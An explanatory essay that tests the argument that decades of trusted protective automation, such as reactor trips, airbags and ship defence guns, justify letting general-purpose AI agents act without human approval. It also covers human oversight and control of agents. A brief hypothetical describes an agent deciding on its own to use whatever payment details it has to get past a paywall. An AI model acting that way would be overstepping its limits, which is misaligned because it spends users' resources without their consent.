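# Does fast protective automation justify autonomy for general-purpose AI agents?

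## What protective automation and general-purpose agents are

Protective automation is equipment that detects a defined danger and acts against it without waiting for a person. Examples include relays that disconnect faulty power lines, airbags, and systems that brake a car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps and tools across many kinds of task. People have let protective machines act unsupervised for decades, and some argue that anyone who accepts this must also accept unsupervised AI agents. This is the precedent argument. Judging it requires some knowledge of what each kind of machine does while it runs.

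### A reactor shutdown from start to finish

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction in its fuel. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so inserting all of them at once stops it. Engineers call this sudden shutdown a reactor trip. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the equipment that trips reactors built by Combustion Engineering. It lists ten conditions that cause a trip, including excessive power, low coolant flow and high coolant pressure.

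If the pumps that feed water to the steam generators fail, for example, the steam generators remove less heat, so the coolant gets hotter and its pressure rises. Four transmitters measure that pressure, and each sends its reading to a separate channel, where an electronic comparator checks it against a set point, a limit that engineers chose beforehand. Reaching the set point is the trigger, the measured condition that makes a protective machine act. The comparator checks only the pressure, not what caused it to rise, so a turbine that stops at full power or a rod that someone withdraws by mistake can produce the same trigger.

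When a reading reaches the limit, the comparator cuts the current to its relays, which are electrically operated switches. Six small circuits, one for each pair of the four channels, combine the results, and the reactor trips if both channels in any pair have reached the limit. Engineers call this a two-out-of-four vote. Both channels must reach the limit for the same quantity, so one high pressure reading and one low flow reading do not trip the reactor.

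After the vote, further relays lose their current and open the circuit breakers that supply the magnetic coils holding up the rods. Each breaker has two separate mechanisms for opening it, in case one sticks. The coils lose power, the rods drop into the core, and the chain reaction stops. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, and other equipment cools it. The reactor reaches a safe state, in which people can leave it without it doing harm, only when it is both shut down and cooled.

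The system uses four channels and requires two votes because it must guard against two kinds of error. A demand is an occasion on which a protective machine ought to act. Failing to act on a demand is a missed action, and acting without one is a false action, which engineers call a spurious trip. With a single sensor, one fault can cause a missed action. If either of two sensors can trip the reactor, one faulty sensor can no longer cause a missed action, but it can shut down a healthy plant. A two-out-of-three vote prevents any single faulty signal from causing either error. However, the NRC manual explains that this arrangement is vulnerable during testing. Technicians put the channel under test into its tripped condition, so until the test ends, one bad signal from either of the other two will trip the reactor. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass the one being tested and still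 have a two-out-of-three vote among the rest.

Other designers struck the balance differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes an arrangement in which four switches monitor the water level in the reactor vessel, two in each of two trip channels. A trip needs at least one switch from each channel, so two low readings in the same channel are not enough, although any two would cause a trip under the Combustion Engineering vote. In Westinghouse plants, according to another NRC manual, each protective function has two to four instruments, physically separated and electrically isolated from one another.

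Most of the limits are fixed, but the limit on reactor power changes. It is normally about ten percentage points above the current power level. If a plant runs at 20% of full power, the limit is 30%. When operators raise power to 26%, an alarm sounds, and they must press buttons to raise the limit to 40% before going much further. They repeat this until the limit reaches its maximum of 106.5%. When power falls, the equipment lowers the limit automatically, but only a person can raise it.

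### The rules for reactor protection

The US rules for such systems are in the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an appendix to the federal regulations on reactor licensing (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A). Five of the criteria are relevant to this report.

Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act without an operator's command to keep the fuel within its design limits during "anticipated operational occurrences". These are upsets that designers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as the loss of all outside power. The system must also sense accidents and start the equipment that deals with them.

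Criterion 21 requires enough redundancy that no single failure disables the protective function, and technicians must be able to test the system while the reactor runs. The regulation counts several breakdowns caused by one occurrence as a single failure, so four sensors that the same burst pipe would destroy do not satisfy the rule. Criterion 22 requires that natural disasters, accidents and routine maintenance not defeat the redundant channels. It also calls for different kinds of component, or different operating principles, where practical.

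Under Criterion 23, the system must fail into a safe state, or one the designers have shown to be acceptable, when it loses power, is disconnected or meets conditions such as fire and extreme heat. In the Combustion Engineering design, the rods stay up only while the holding current flows, so a power cut has the same effect as a trip signal.

Criterion 24 requires protection systems to be separate from control systems. Control systems run the plant from hour to hour, adjusting power and water levels. Protection systems act when something has gone wrong, possibly in the control system itself, so they must still work when a control component fails. Combustion Engineering gave the two systems different detectors and no shared inputs.

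More detailed requirements come from IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that the NRC has written into its regulations. The standard starts from a document called the design basis. The NRC's licensing rules, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, define design bases as information identifying the specific functions a piece of equipment must perform and the specific values, or ranges of values, that bound its design. For a protection system, engineers write down which events it must handle, which quantities it measures, what the limits are, how quickly it must respond, and its operating conditions, meaning the circumstances for which they design and test it. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells NRC reviewers to check that each item in this document has "one and only one interpretation".

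Under two other provisions of IEEE 603, a human decision is not the safe default. One sets minimum criteria that designers must meet to justify relying on an operator to start a protective action by hand. The other concerns actions that have already begun. The NRC guidance directs reviewers to look for "seal-in" features, circuits that hold the trip signal so that the action runs to completion even if the reading that caused it returns to normal. An operator must then deliberately reset the system.

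An older standard, IEEE 279, defines a protective function as sensing one or more variables, processing the signals, and beginning and completing the protective action at values fixed by the design basis. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) restates this definition.

The criteria above are those in force in August 2026, but the rules are changing. Applicants for new reactors have followed the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which adds an explicit requirement to address common-cause failures, single faults that disable several redundant channels together. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its regulations for both existing and new reactors. Its stated aims include removing outdated requirements and allowing more flexibility, according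 to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

### How a general-purpose agent works

The individual steps of a general-purpose agent have nothing like a design basis, because the agent works them out as it goes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, defines AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". This means that the software makes a plan for the case in front of it, in a setting where the same action can have different results, for example because a web page has changed or a colleague hasn't replied. The paper acknowledges that the field has no settled definition, but finds that recent agent products can typically split a goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention.

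This happens in a loop. A person types a goal, and a program passes it to a language model along with a description of the available tools. These are pieces of software that let the model act outside itself, for instance by searching the web, running a calculation or sending an email. The model produces a plan and a request to use one of the tools. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another request and may revise the plan. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost set by the developers. Developers can also add a guard, a separate automatic check that can block an action before it takes effect.

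*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an agent that helps research and write a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The agent might plan to survey the literature, read a few works closely, form research questions and then look for data. Partway through, it finds that an article it wants is behind a paywall. In one version, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. An agent working alone would have to decide for itself whether to look for a free copy, use a different article or try to buy access with whatever payment details it had. Unlike a reactor trip, this task requires the agent to make a choice that probably no one specified beforehand.

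How much of the work the model directs varies a great deal between systems. Mitchell and her co-authors distinguish five levels, adapting an earlier scale:

| Level | What the model determines | What people determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the course of the program, which only displays the model's output | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several ready-made paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
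| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the system writes and then runs | Nothing, on this scale |

A reactor protection system doesn't fit in this table because it contains no learned model. Its logic is most like the router's, a plain "if this, then that", except that engineers wrote both the condition and the consequence. General-purpose agents belong in the bottom two rows.

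The boundary of the last row is less clear than it looks in the table, where any system that creates and executes new code counts as fully autonomous. In the text of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they argue that nobody should build such systems. A coding agent that writes a script and runs it in a sealed test environment, with no network access and nothing valuable to delete, fits the description in the table but arguably not the one in the text. Agents now routinely write and run code, so the constraints around the code are probably a better guide to the danger than the fact that a model wrote it.

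### Three things called autonomy

People call both the reactor trip and the agent autonomous, and the word covers at least three separate properties.

Autonomy here means that a machine may act without anyone approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it similarly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The essay grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats the choice of role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day in the background unchecked, while a far more capable one with a web browser and many other tools may need approval before every step.

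A machine may also choose the means, and the five levels in the table measure how much choice it has. The calculator agent has almost none, however long it runs unattended, while the browser agent has a great deal, even if a person approves each step.

Finally, a machine might choose the goal. Neither scale covers this in much detail. Even at the top level of the table, Mitchell and her co-authors' sample code starts from a user's request.

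Protective automation acts without approval but has neither of the other properties. Engineers chose the goal when they decided to protect the fuel and the coolant system, and they chose the means when they wired the breakers to the rods. They also wrote the rule that moves the power limit. The system remains under human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to understand, stop or reverse what a machine does. Operators can test the channels, bypass one for maintenance, trip the reactor by hand and decide when to restart it, but the seal-in circuits prevent them from interrupting a trip halfway.

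A general-purpose agent, by definition, chooses its own means. Whether it also acts without approval depends on how its developers and users set it up, and the precedent argument is about the cases where it does. A person normally sets its goal, but the line between means and goals blurs once the agent splits a request into parts. If someone asks for a report and the agent decides it first needs access to a paid database, getting that access is a means to the report, but it is also the agent's goal for the next twenty steps.

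## The argument from accepted machines, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the precedent argument looks like this:

1. Society accepts some machines that act unsupervised.
2. It is right to accept them.
3. The reason for accepting them also holds for general-purpose agents.
4. So it is acceptable for general-purpose agents to act unsupervised.

"Unsupervised" means only that nobody approves each action. People may still have tested the machine and kept the power to switch it off.

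Premise 1 is a factual claim about what people put up with, and premise 2 is a judgement about whether they should. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is evidence for premise 2, because if engineers, regulators and the public have lived with a machine for decades, they probably had good reason to. This evidence is stronger the more carefully they thought about accepting the machine.

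The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which assumes that there was a reason, or rationale, for letting the machine act alone and that this reason also applies to agents. Strictly, the premise also requires that nothing else about agents outweighs the reason. For example, an agent and a reactor trip might both have to act faster than a person can, but the agent might still be unacceptable because it can also delete the plant's records.

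### A weak version and a strong version

In the strong version of the argument, set out in the four steps above, accepted machines justify unsupervised agents. In the weak version, they are only counterexamples to the claim that no machine may ever act without a person's approval.

The weak version disputes only the claim that machines may never act without approval, so it needs just one counterexample and no premise about agents. A reactor's protection system acts without an operator's command, and an airbag inflates long before a driver could press a button. Anyone who holds that claim has to condemn both devices and accept more damaged reactors and more road deaths. Hardly anyone would, so the weak version succeeds.

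Refuting the claim matters less if nobody held it, and few critics of AI agents seem to. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) call strongly for human oversight, but they state outright that they do not object to autonomous AI as such. They object to systems that can develop their own objectives and have no responsible human oversight. They list the thermostat as the simplest kind of agent and raise no objection to it.

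The weak version had opponents in the debate about weapons. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons argued that such weapons could never comply with the law of armed conflict, for instance because they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, answered that armed forces already had them. She defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on information it gathers and constraints that people programmed beforehand. Several weapons in service fitted the definition, and states were using them lawfully and with little criticism, so the class could not be inherently unlawful. Crootof concluded that states needed to agree on international regulation soon. She did not infer that every autonomous weapon is acceptable.

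Her restraint shows that the weak version is useful for making people who object to an agent explain what is wrong with that machine doing that task. They can't object only that nobody approved the action, because nobody approves each airbag deployment either.

### The quarrel over weapons already in service

Writers on weapons have argued about accepted machines at the greatest length, and they most often cite the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun can search for a target, evaluate it, fire and check whether it hit, without human help. Chansoria (2015) reports that the US Navy has used it since 1980 and describes it and similar defences as generally accepted tools of war. Canellas and Haga, who hold that autonomous weapons "are already here", also point to a German system that protects vehicles by launching grenades at incoming missiles in under 400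 milliseconds. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves, under human supervision, against attacks that leave a person too little time to respond.

In July 2015 a large group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, objected that such weapons already existed. The Australian Navy had used close-in guns of the Phalanx type for years, and nobody complained. He attributed the lack of complaints to the "virtually nil" risk of killing a civilian, since the guns operate far out at sea and fire only at objects approaching in a hostile way, usually very fast and descending towards the ship.

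This explanation mostly limits the precedent. If people accept the gun because it fires over empty water, their acceptance doesn't support using a similar gun in a city, let alone an agent with access to a company's payment system. Galliott wanted existing law to confine these weapons to very narrow circumstances, a much more limited position than the title of his article suggests.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had helped publish the letter, replied in The Conversation that August. He pointed out that the Phalanx is defensive, while the signatories had asked only for a ban on offensive weapons. He added that existing weapons can still be banned. Anti-personnel mines existed before the Ottawa Treaty banned them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before a UN ban took effect in 1998.

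Walsh is right that we can't infer that a weapon is permissible from the fact that we already have it, and his examples show this. But they don't refute an argument that starts from weapons we are justified in accepting. Governments banned mines after deciding that they should no longer tolerate them, whereas Walsh writes that he and his fellow signatories "have nothing against defensive weapons". So he accepts premise 2 for the Phalanx but disputes premise 3, because he thinks offensive weapons differ from defensive ones in a way that matters.

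Other writers doubt that this line can be drawn consistently. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, illustrates the difficulty: if a missile counts as defensive when it hits a target 100 miles away, why is it offensive when it hits the same target in port? Some weapons in service already fall on the wrong side of Walsh's line. The Israeli Harpy drone flies to an area and attacks enemy radars there, and the person who launches it doesn't know which ones it will hit. Crootof reports that Israel has sold it to four other countries. So some governments have evidently accepted a machine that searches for targets, but that doesn't mean society has.

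One can also resist the precedent by denying that the accepted weapons belong to the disputed class. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* treats defensive systems that fire without a human command as precursors to autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz likewise argue that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what worries people about future ones. Crootof instead draws the boundary at whether a person must act before the weapon uses lethal force against a particular target. She considers the other differences between the Phalanx and the Terminator far less important.

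This disagreement over definitions can't decide premise 3. Calling the Phalanx an autonomous weapon or a precursor doesn't change whether the reason for accepting it also applies to the next machine.

The essay on The Cove comes closer to stating such a reason. It rejects the common term "human out of the loop" for machines that select and attack targets without further human input. Even a landmine, on this view, depends on human decisions, because someone designed it to go off under a certain weight and someone else chose where to bury it. The essay prefers the term "human-starts-the-loop", meaning that people set the conditions under which the weapon will act and then activate it. Crews of ships with Aegis, a US air-defence system, already work this way, and a crew in the crowded Persian Gulf would choose different settings from one far out in the Pacific.

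The author applies the idea only to fights that move too fast for people. In today's drone strikes, operators have minutes or hours to decide, and the author insists that a person must approve each attack. A defender of AI agents who borrows the phrase should accept this restriction too, and much of what agents do, such as researching a report, leaves plenty of time for a person to check the work.

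Elsewhere in the same essay, the author argues that it is too late to debate whether weapons should be autonomous, since armies adopt whatever is practical and affordable, and even a papal bull failed to stop the crossbow. This prediction could be correct without making the weapons acceptable. A later article in The Conversation, on the history of military robots, argues similarly from the proximity fuse of the Second World War, which set off a shell at a chosen distance from its target. It concludes, without addressing premise 2, that the question is no longer so much whether to use autonomous weapons, because "we already use them".

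### Versions about AI

Few people state the argument in full for general-purpose agents. Adewumi and his co-authors collected and answered six arguments in favour of fully autonomous AI, none of which is based on relays, airbags or ship guns. The six are that removing people would speed up progress, that developers could make AI friendly, that safety protocols would contain the risks, that agents would cooperate with people, that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical, and that full autonomy is unattainable anyway. One list is weak evidence, but it suggests that people more often mention the precedent argument in passing than work it out.

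Matt Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, comes closest to a developed version of the argument in *The red flag for AI?*. He compares human review of AI decisions with Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Cars held to walking pace lost most of their usefulness, and Palmer thinks AI will too if a person has to check every decision before it takes effect. He accepts that AI can repeat one error on a large scale, but he expects that testing before release, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system will control this risk better than a reviewer would.

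The red flag comparison is a good argument against one kind of supervision but a weaker one for having none, because the car behind the flag had a driver. Removing the flag took away a second, very slow check on a machine that a person was still steering. Palmer doesn't argue for removing all supervision. He would keep a human for the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, and he wants managers to audit the rest.

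In his more revealing comparison, he writes that controlling AI looks "very much like managing a person", with clear goals, limits on access to data, and reviews that become lighter as trust grows. This precedent differs from the reactor trip, because nobody gives a relay more freedom as they come to trust it. If an agent may act alone because it resembles a good employee, the long history of protective automation adds nothing to the case for autonomy.

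The choice between such comparisons can settle the answer in advance, as Crootof (2018) showed for weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*. The law treats a weapon as lawful or unlawful in itself and regulates its design, but it treats a soldier as someone who can act either way and tries to guide the soldier's conduct through training and accountability. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians meets the legal standard for a weapon, because a commander can still use it where there are no civilians, but not the standard for a soldier. Crootof found that both sides of the debate switched between the two comparisons when it suited them, and she admitted to having done so herself.

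She also suggested that the existing systems cause so little controversy because lawyers can compare them to older weapons and regulate them accordingly. She thought this would become harder with weapons that learn in the field. By the same reasoning, it would be harder to extend the rules for relays to an agent that works out its own plan than to another relay.

### How to test a precedent

Philosophers understand fairly well how arguments from analogy go wrong. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives their usual form: A resembles B in some known respects and has a further feature, so B probably has that feature too.

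Counting resemblances can be a badly misleading way to judge such an argument. In an example that Bartha takes from another philosopher, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the shared logic has nothing to do with flocking. Similarly, a relay and an AI agent might both run on electricity, act in milliseconds and have an off switch, and all of this could be irrelevant to whether the agent should have autonomy.

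Bartha instead proposes two conditions. In the original case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it. For the precedent argument, this means finding out what made the relay acceptable before asking whether an agent has it. Bartha also lists the textbook guideline that a weaker conclusion is easier to support, which fits the two versions of the argument well.

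A series of British cases from his entry illustrates the method. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a woman who fell ill because it contained a dead snail. The maker had to take reasonable care because careless work could foreseeably hurt the drinker, who had no chance to inspect the contents first. Judges later applied the principle to engineers whose bad repair work made a lift collapse. They refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the judges decided by the chance to inspect, because the lack of that chance was part of the reason for the original ruling.

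A critic who accepts the reactor trip but rejects the agent is doing what lawyers call distinguishing a case. Grant Lamond explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not distinguish an earlier case on a ground that would make the earlier decision wrong. Likewise, the critic can't reject an agent on the ground that it acts without approval, or that it sometimes acts when it shouldn't, since reactor protection does both. The critic needs a difference that counts against the agent but not against the reactor trip, such as the agent's lack of a defined trigger.

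Defenders of agents face a restriction too, because the reason behind a decision may apply only to the category at hand. Lamond's example is the English rule that duress is no defence to murder. If the reason for the rule is that deliberate killing is unique, it gives no ground for denying the defence to someone who disabled a victim under threat. Perhaps some protective machines are likewise acceptable for reasons that apply only to their kind, in which case they set no precedent for anything else.

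According to Lamond, someone faced with an analogy can either agree that the cases are alike, find a relevant difference, or decide that the original judgement was mistaken. English law held for a long time that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly found the rule objectionable, and nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. Courts often have to follow a bad precedent, but the rest of us don't, and Lamond argues that equality doesn't require repeating a mistake. The precedent argument therefore fails for any machine that people should not have accepted.

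### Acceptance or drift

This is a real possibility for some of the machines in the weapons debate. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air-defence systems, which identify, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles and which at least 89 militaries use. They catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems, then looked closely at how people and machines had worked together in four systems involved in disasters. The disasters included the shooting down of three airliners (Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020) and Patriot missile strikes on friendly aircraft.

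Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as militaries automated one task after another. The operator's remaining task was small but "impossibly complex", because it meant judging within moments whether a fast and complicated system had classified an object correctly. Experts on human-machine interaction had recognised the problem, and militaries had changed some of their operating practices in response, but they had not reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of use had produced an unspoken norm, in which a reduced role for the operator came to seem appropriate without anyone openly deciding that it was.

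If they are right, air defence is poor evidence for premise 2. Long use is evidence that a practice is sound when people have examined it and could have rejected it, but much weaker evidence when the practice grew by small steps that nobody assessed together. Galliott's observation that one never hears objections to ship guns would be consistent with either history.

Some of the steps, however, were certainly deliberate. According to the essay on The Cove, the US Navy gave Aegis an autonomous mode because it had recognised that people could not process several incoming missiles fast enough. Bode and Watts chose their four systems because those systems had failed, so their study can't show how often air defences go wrong or whether more active operators would have done better. They also describe the norm as unspoken, which makes it hard to confirm or disprove. Perhaps the most likely explanation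 is that officers and engineers had good reasons for most of the individual changes, but nobody decided on their combined effect.

Premise 1 has a problem because some of its most familiar examples show acceptance only of supervised machines. Bode and Watts argue that critics have mostly left air defence alone because they assumed that strict limits kept it under meaningful human control. If so, those critics have not accepted unsupervised air defence. Crootof classifies weapons by what they are capable of, but she notes that militaries run many of the weapons on her list only in modes where a person approves or monitors each attack. The systems that Scharre and Horowitz counted in 30 countries also had human supervisors.

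Premises 1 and 2 are much better supported for reactor protection, and both look secure. The NRC publishes its criteria, engineers write down what each system must do, and the agency proposes changes publicly before adopting them. But a reactor trip is very unlike a general-purpose agent, which is a problem for the strong version of the argument. Air defence is somewhat closer, since it has to identify an unknown object before deciding whether to attack it, but its acceptance is much less clear.

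The same drift could happen with AI agents. Palmer remarks, with approval, that working practice has already moved away from having a person check every decision, and that policy and guidance have yet to catch up. The practice may well be sensible. But if someone cites it in ten years as proof that society has accepted unsupervised agents, it will matter whether anyone ever decided that society should accept them.

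### Five possible reasons for acceptance

Where acceptance does look deliberate, premise 3 depends on the reason for it. The writers above and the rules for reactors suggest five candidates:

1. No person could act in time. Scharre and Horowitz describe defensive weapons in these terms, and the author on The Cove would allow human-starts-the-loop only where this is true.
2. People made the decision in advance. Engineers chose the pressure at which a reactor trips, and the equipment only carries out their choice when the moment comes.
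3. Someone had shown that the machine was reliable. Crootof writes of regulating weapons "with a proven track record", and the reactor rules demand redundancy and regular testing.
4. A wrong action does limited harm. This is Galliott's explanation for the ship guns, and it also fits a spurious reactor trip, which shuts down a healthy plant.
5. The machine gets better results than a person would. Chansoria thinks that autonomous weapons would deserve serious consideration if they could stop terrorists while sparing civilians. Crootof points out that machines don't get tired and don't act out of anger or fear.

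Which agents the precedent covers depends on which of these reasons justifies it. If better results alone are enough, it covers any agent that outperforms the person it replaces, whatever the task. But an agent that chooses its own steps is hard to justify if the decision has to be made in advance, however well the agent performs.

The reasons may also work only in combination. Lamond notes that the rationale for a decision can rest on several factors that reinforce one another, so a new case that shares only one of them gets only part of the support. A reactor trip is clearly acceptable, but it arguably has all five features, so it is a poor guide to which of them make it acceptable. Machines that have only some of the features are more informative. A Patriot battery has to act quickly and works within settings that people chose beforehand, but the harm from its wrong actions is not limited.

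## Speed: when no person could act in time

Lack of time is the most familiar of the five reasons. To prevent a harm, a person must notice the danger, decide what to do and do it, and the equipment then takes a moment to work. If all this takes longer than the time left before the harm happens, no person can prevent it, however skilled or alert, and only a machine acting alone could.

A short circuit on a high-voltage power line is the clearest case. When lightning or a fallen tree causes one, relays and circuit breakers usually disconnect the line within tens of milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when an expected light comes on, and a grid operator would first have to find out which of many lines had failed. Meanwhile the current could wreck equipment and throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid.

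### The minutes that nuclear rules allow

Some reactor faults develop slowly enough for a person to respond, so regulators have had to decide how much time is enough. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that a plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes without anyone having to act. Faults that develop faster need safety systems that start automatically.

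Under the guide, the time allowed for operators to respond starts when the control room shows that the plant needs a safety system. Designers must allow at least 30 minutes for operators to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, even if they expect this to take ten. Designers may not count on anyone carrying out the plan until that time has passed. The operators must finish carrying it out while the safety system can still start in time to bring the plant to a safe state.

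Suppose cooling must start within 35 minutes of the alarm, and operators would probably need 12 minutes to understand the problem and 8 to open the right valves. They would finish with 15 minutes to spare. But under the rule, the 12 minutes count as 30 and the total comes to 38, so the designers should make the cooling start automatically.

The 30-minute rule excludes some people who could have acted in time. The figure reflects a belief that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing a mass of alarms they don't yet understand. ONR explains that nobody calculated it from how long operators need. ONR might accept a shorter time for a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, can easily tell that something is wrong, and whose remedy is always to stop.

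American engineers have a standard for the same decision. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set requirements for deciding whether operators could perform a safety action or equipment had to do it. The current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a procedure at Salem Unit 2 for switching the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water after a small pipe break. The approved procedure already required operators to take more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the plant's owner introduced a version that required faster responses, with 11.3 minutes available in total. The NRC found that the owner lacked adequate evidence that crews could do this in time if a certain valve failed to close, partly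 because the plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure. The NRC wanted this evidence even though 11 minutes is far longer than the time available to respond to a power-line fault.

In 1982, NRC staff were considering whether to automate more of the operators' work. Their cost-benefit estimate in *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. These rates were not measured, and the staff acknowledged very large uncertainties. If the rates are roughly right, extra time makes operators ten times more reliable, but they still fail ten times as often as the equipment.

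"No time" therefore covers two situations. A power-line fault must be cleared faster than anyone could do it by hand. A person could often start a reactor's cooling in time but might get it wrong too often, and judging that requires evidence about how well both the people and the equipment perform.

### Warning a person or acting for them

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine might collect and sort readings by itself but leave the choice to a person. They accepted machines that decide and act alone where a person has too little time to respond,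 and gave the automatic insertion of reactor control rods as one example. But they warned that automation changes the work of the people who remain.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) later analysed what happens when the machine can be wrong. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, they imagine a car whose computer monitors both the traffic and the driver. If the car ahead brakes hard and the computer judges that the driver hasn't reacted, it can either sound a warning and leave the braking to the driver or apply the brakes itself.

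Three probabilities matter when the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing:

- *d*, the chance that the computer recognises the danger
- *n*, the chance that it recognises that the driver isn't braking
- *r*, the chance that the driver responds to a warning

A warning prevents the accident only if all three things go right, while automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver:

Chance that a warning prevents the accident = *d* × *n* × *r*

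Chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *n*

Since *r* can't be more than 1, braking never does worse than warning. For example, if *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.7, a warning prevents about 66% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The model assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently, and that the brakes and the warning signal work.

The computer may also mistake safe traffic for danger. If the chance of this is *f*, it intervenes wrongly with probability *f* × *n*, whichever design the car has. An unnecessary warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, but unnecessary braking can get the car hit from behind. The computer could reduce *f* by waiting for more information, though a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

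Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine must sometimes take over without being told to, contrary to the principle that a person should always have final authority. They don't put costs into their equations, but it is easy to add them. Let *D* be how often a dangerous situation arises with the driver doing nothing, and *S* how often the traffic is safe and the driver, quite properly, isn't braking. Automatic braking is the better design if:

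*D* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × (cost of an accident) > *S* × *f* × (extra cost of wrong braking over a wrong warning)

The *n* on both sides cancels out. Safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so *f* has to be tiny. Lack of time affects the result through *r*. When the driver has no time to respond, *r* is zero, and every accident prevented counts as a benefit of automatic braking. When an attentive driver has plenty of time, *r* is close to 1, so the benefit of the system acting alone nearly disappears, while its wrong actions remain.

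Drivers don't always want the design that prevents the most accidents. The paper also covers a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or block the manoeuvre by briefly ignoring the steering. Blocking is the most effective option in the model. But in simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept blocked lane changes, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike one that forbids what they want to do. They suggest the stiffer wheel as a compromise, since a determined driver can still turn it.

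### Who sets the pace

In all of these cases harm arrives if nobody acts, so consulting a person uses up some of the little time available to prevent it. With a general-purpose agent, harm usually comes from the agent's own action, so there is time to consult someone first. If a coding agent requests permission to delete a database, the database is safe for as long as the request goes unanswered. An agent's order for office chairs can also wait for approval. These agents work fast because their designers chose to let them, and the designers could make them wait.

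The need for relays to act without a person therefore doesn't directly show that agents must. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that live oversight requires a person who understands the system and can intervene before its decisions do harm. Fuel injection in a car engine happens too fast for this, so engineers set strict limits beforehand that the equipment enforces. The difficulty Manheim and Homewood see with AI-written changes to complex software is that even the developers often don't know what a change will affect. Slowing the agent down wouldn't fix that by itself, although it would leave time to run tests.

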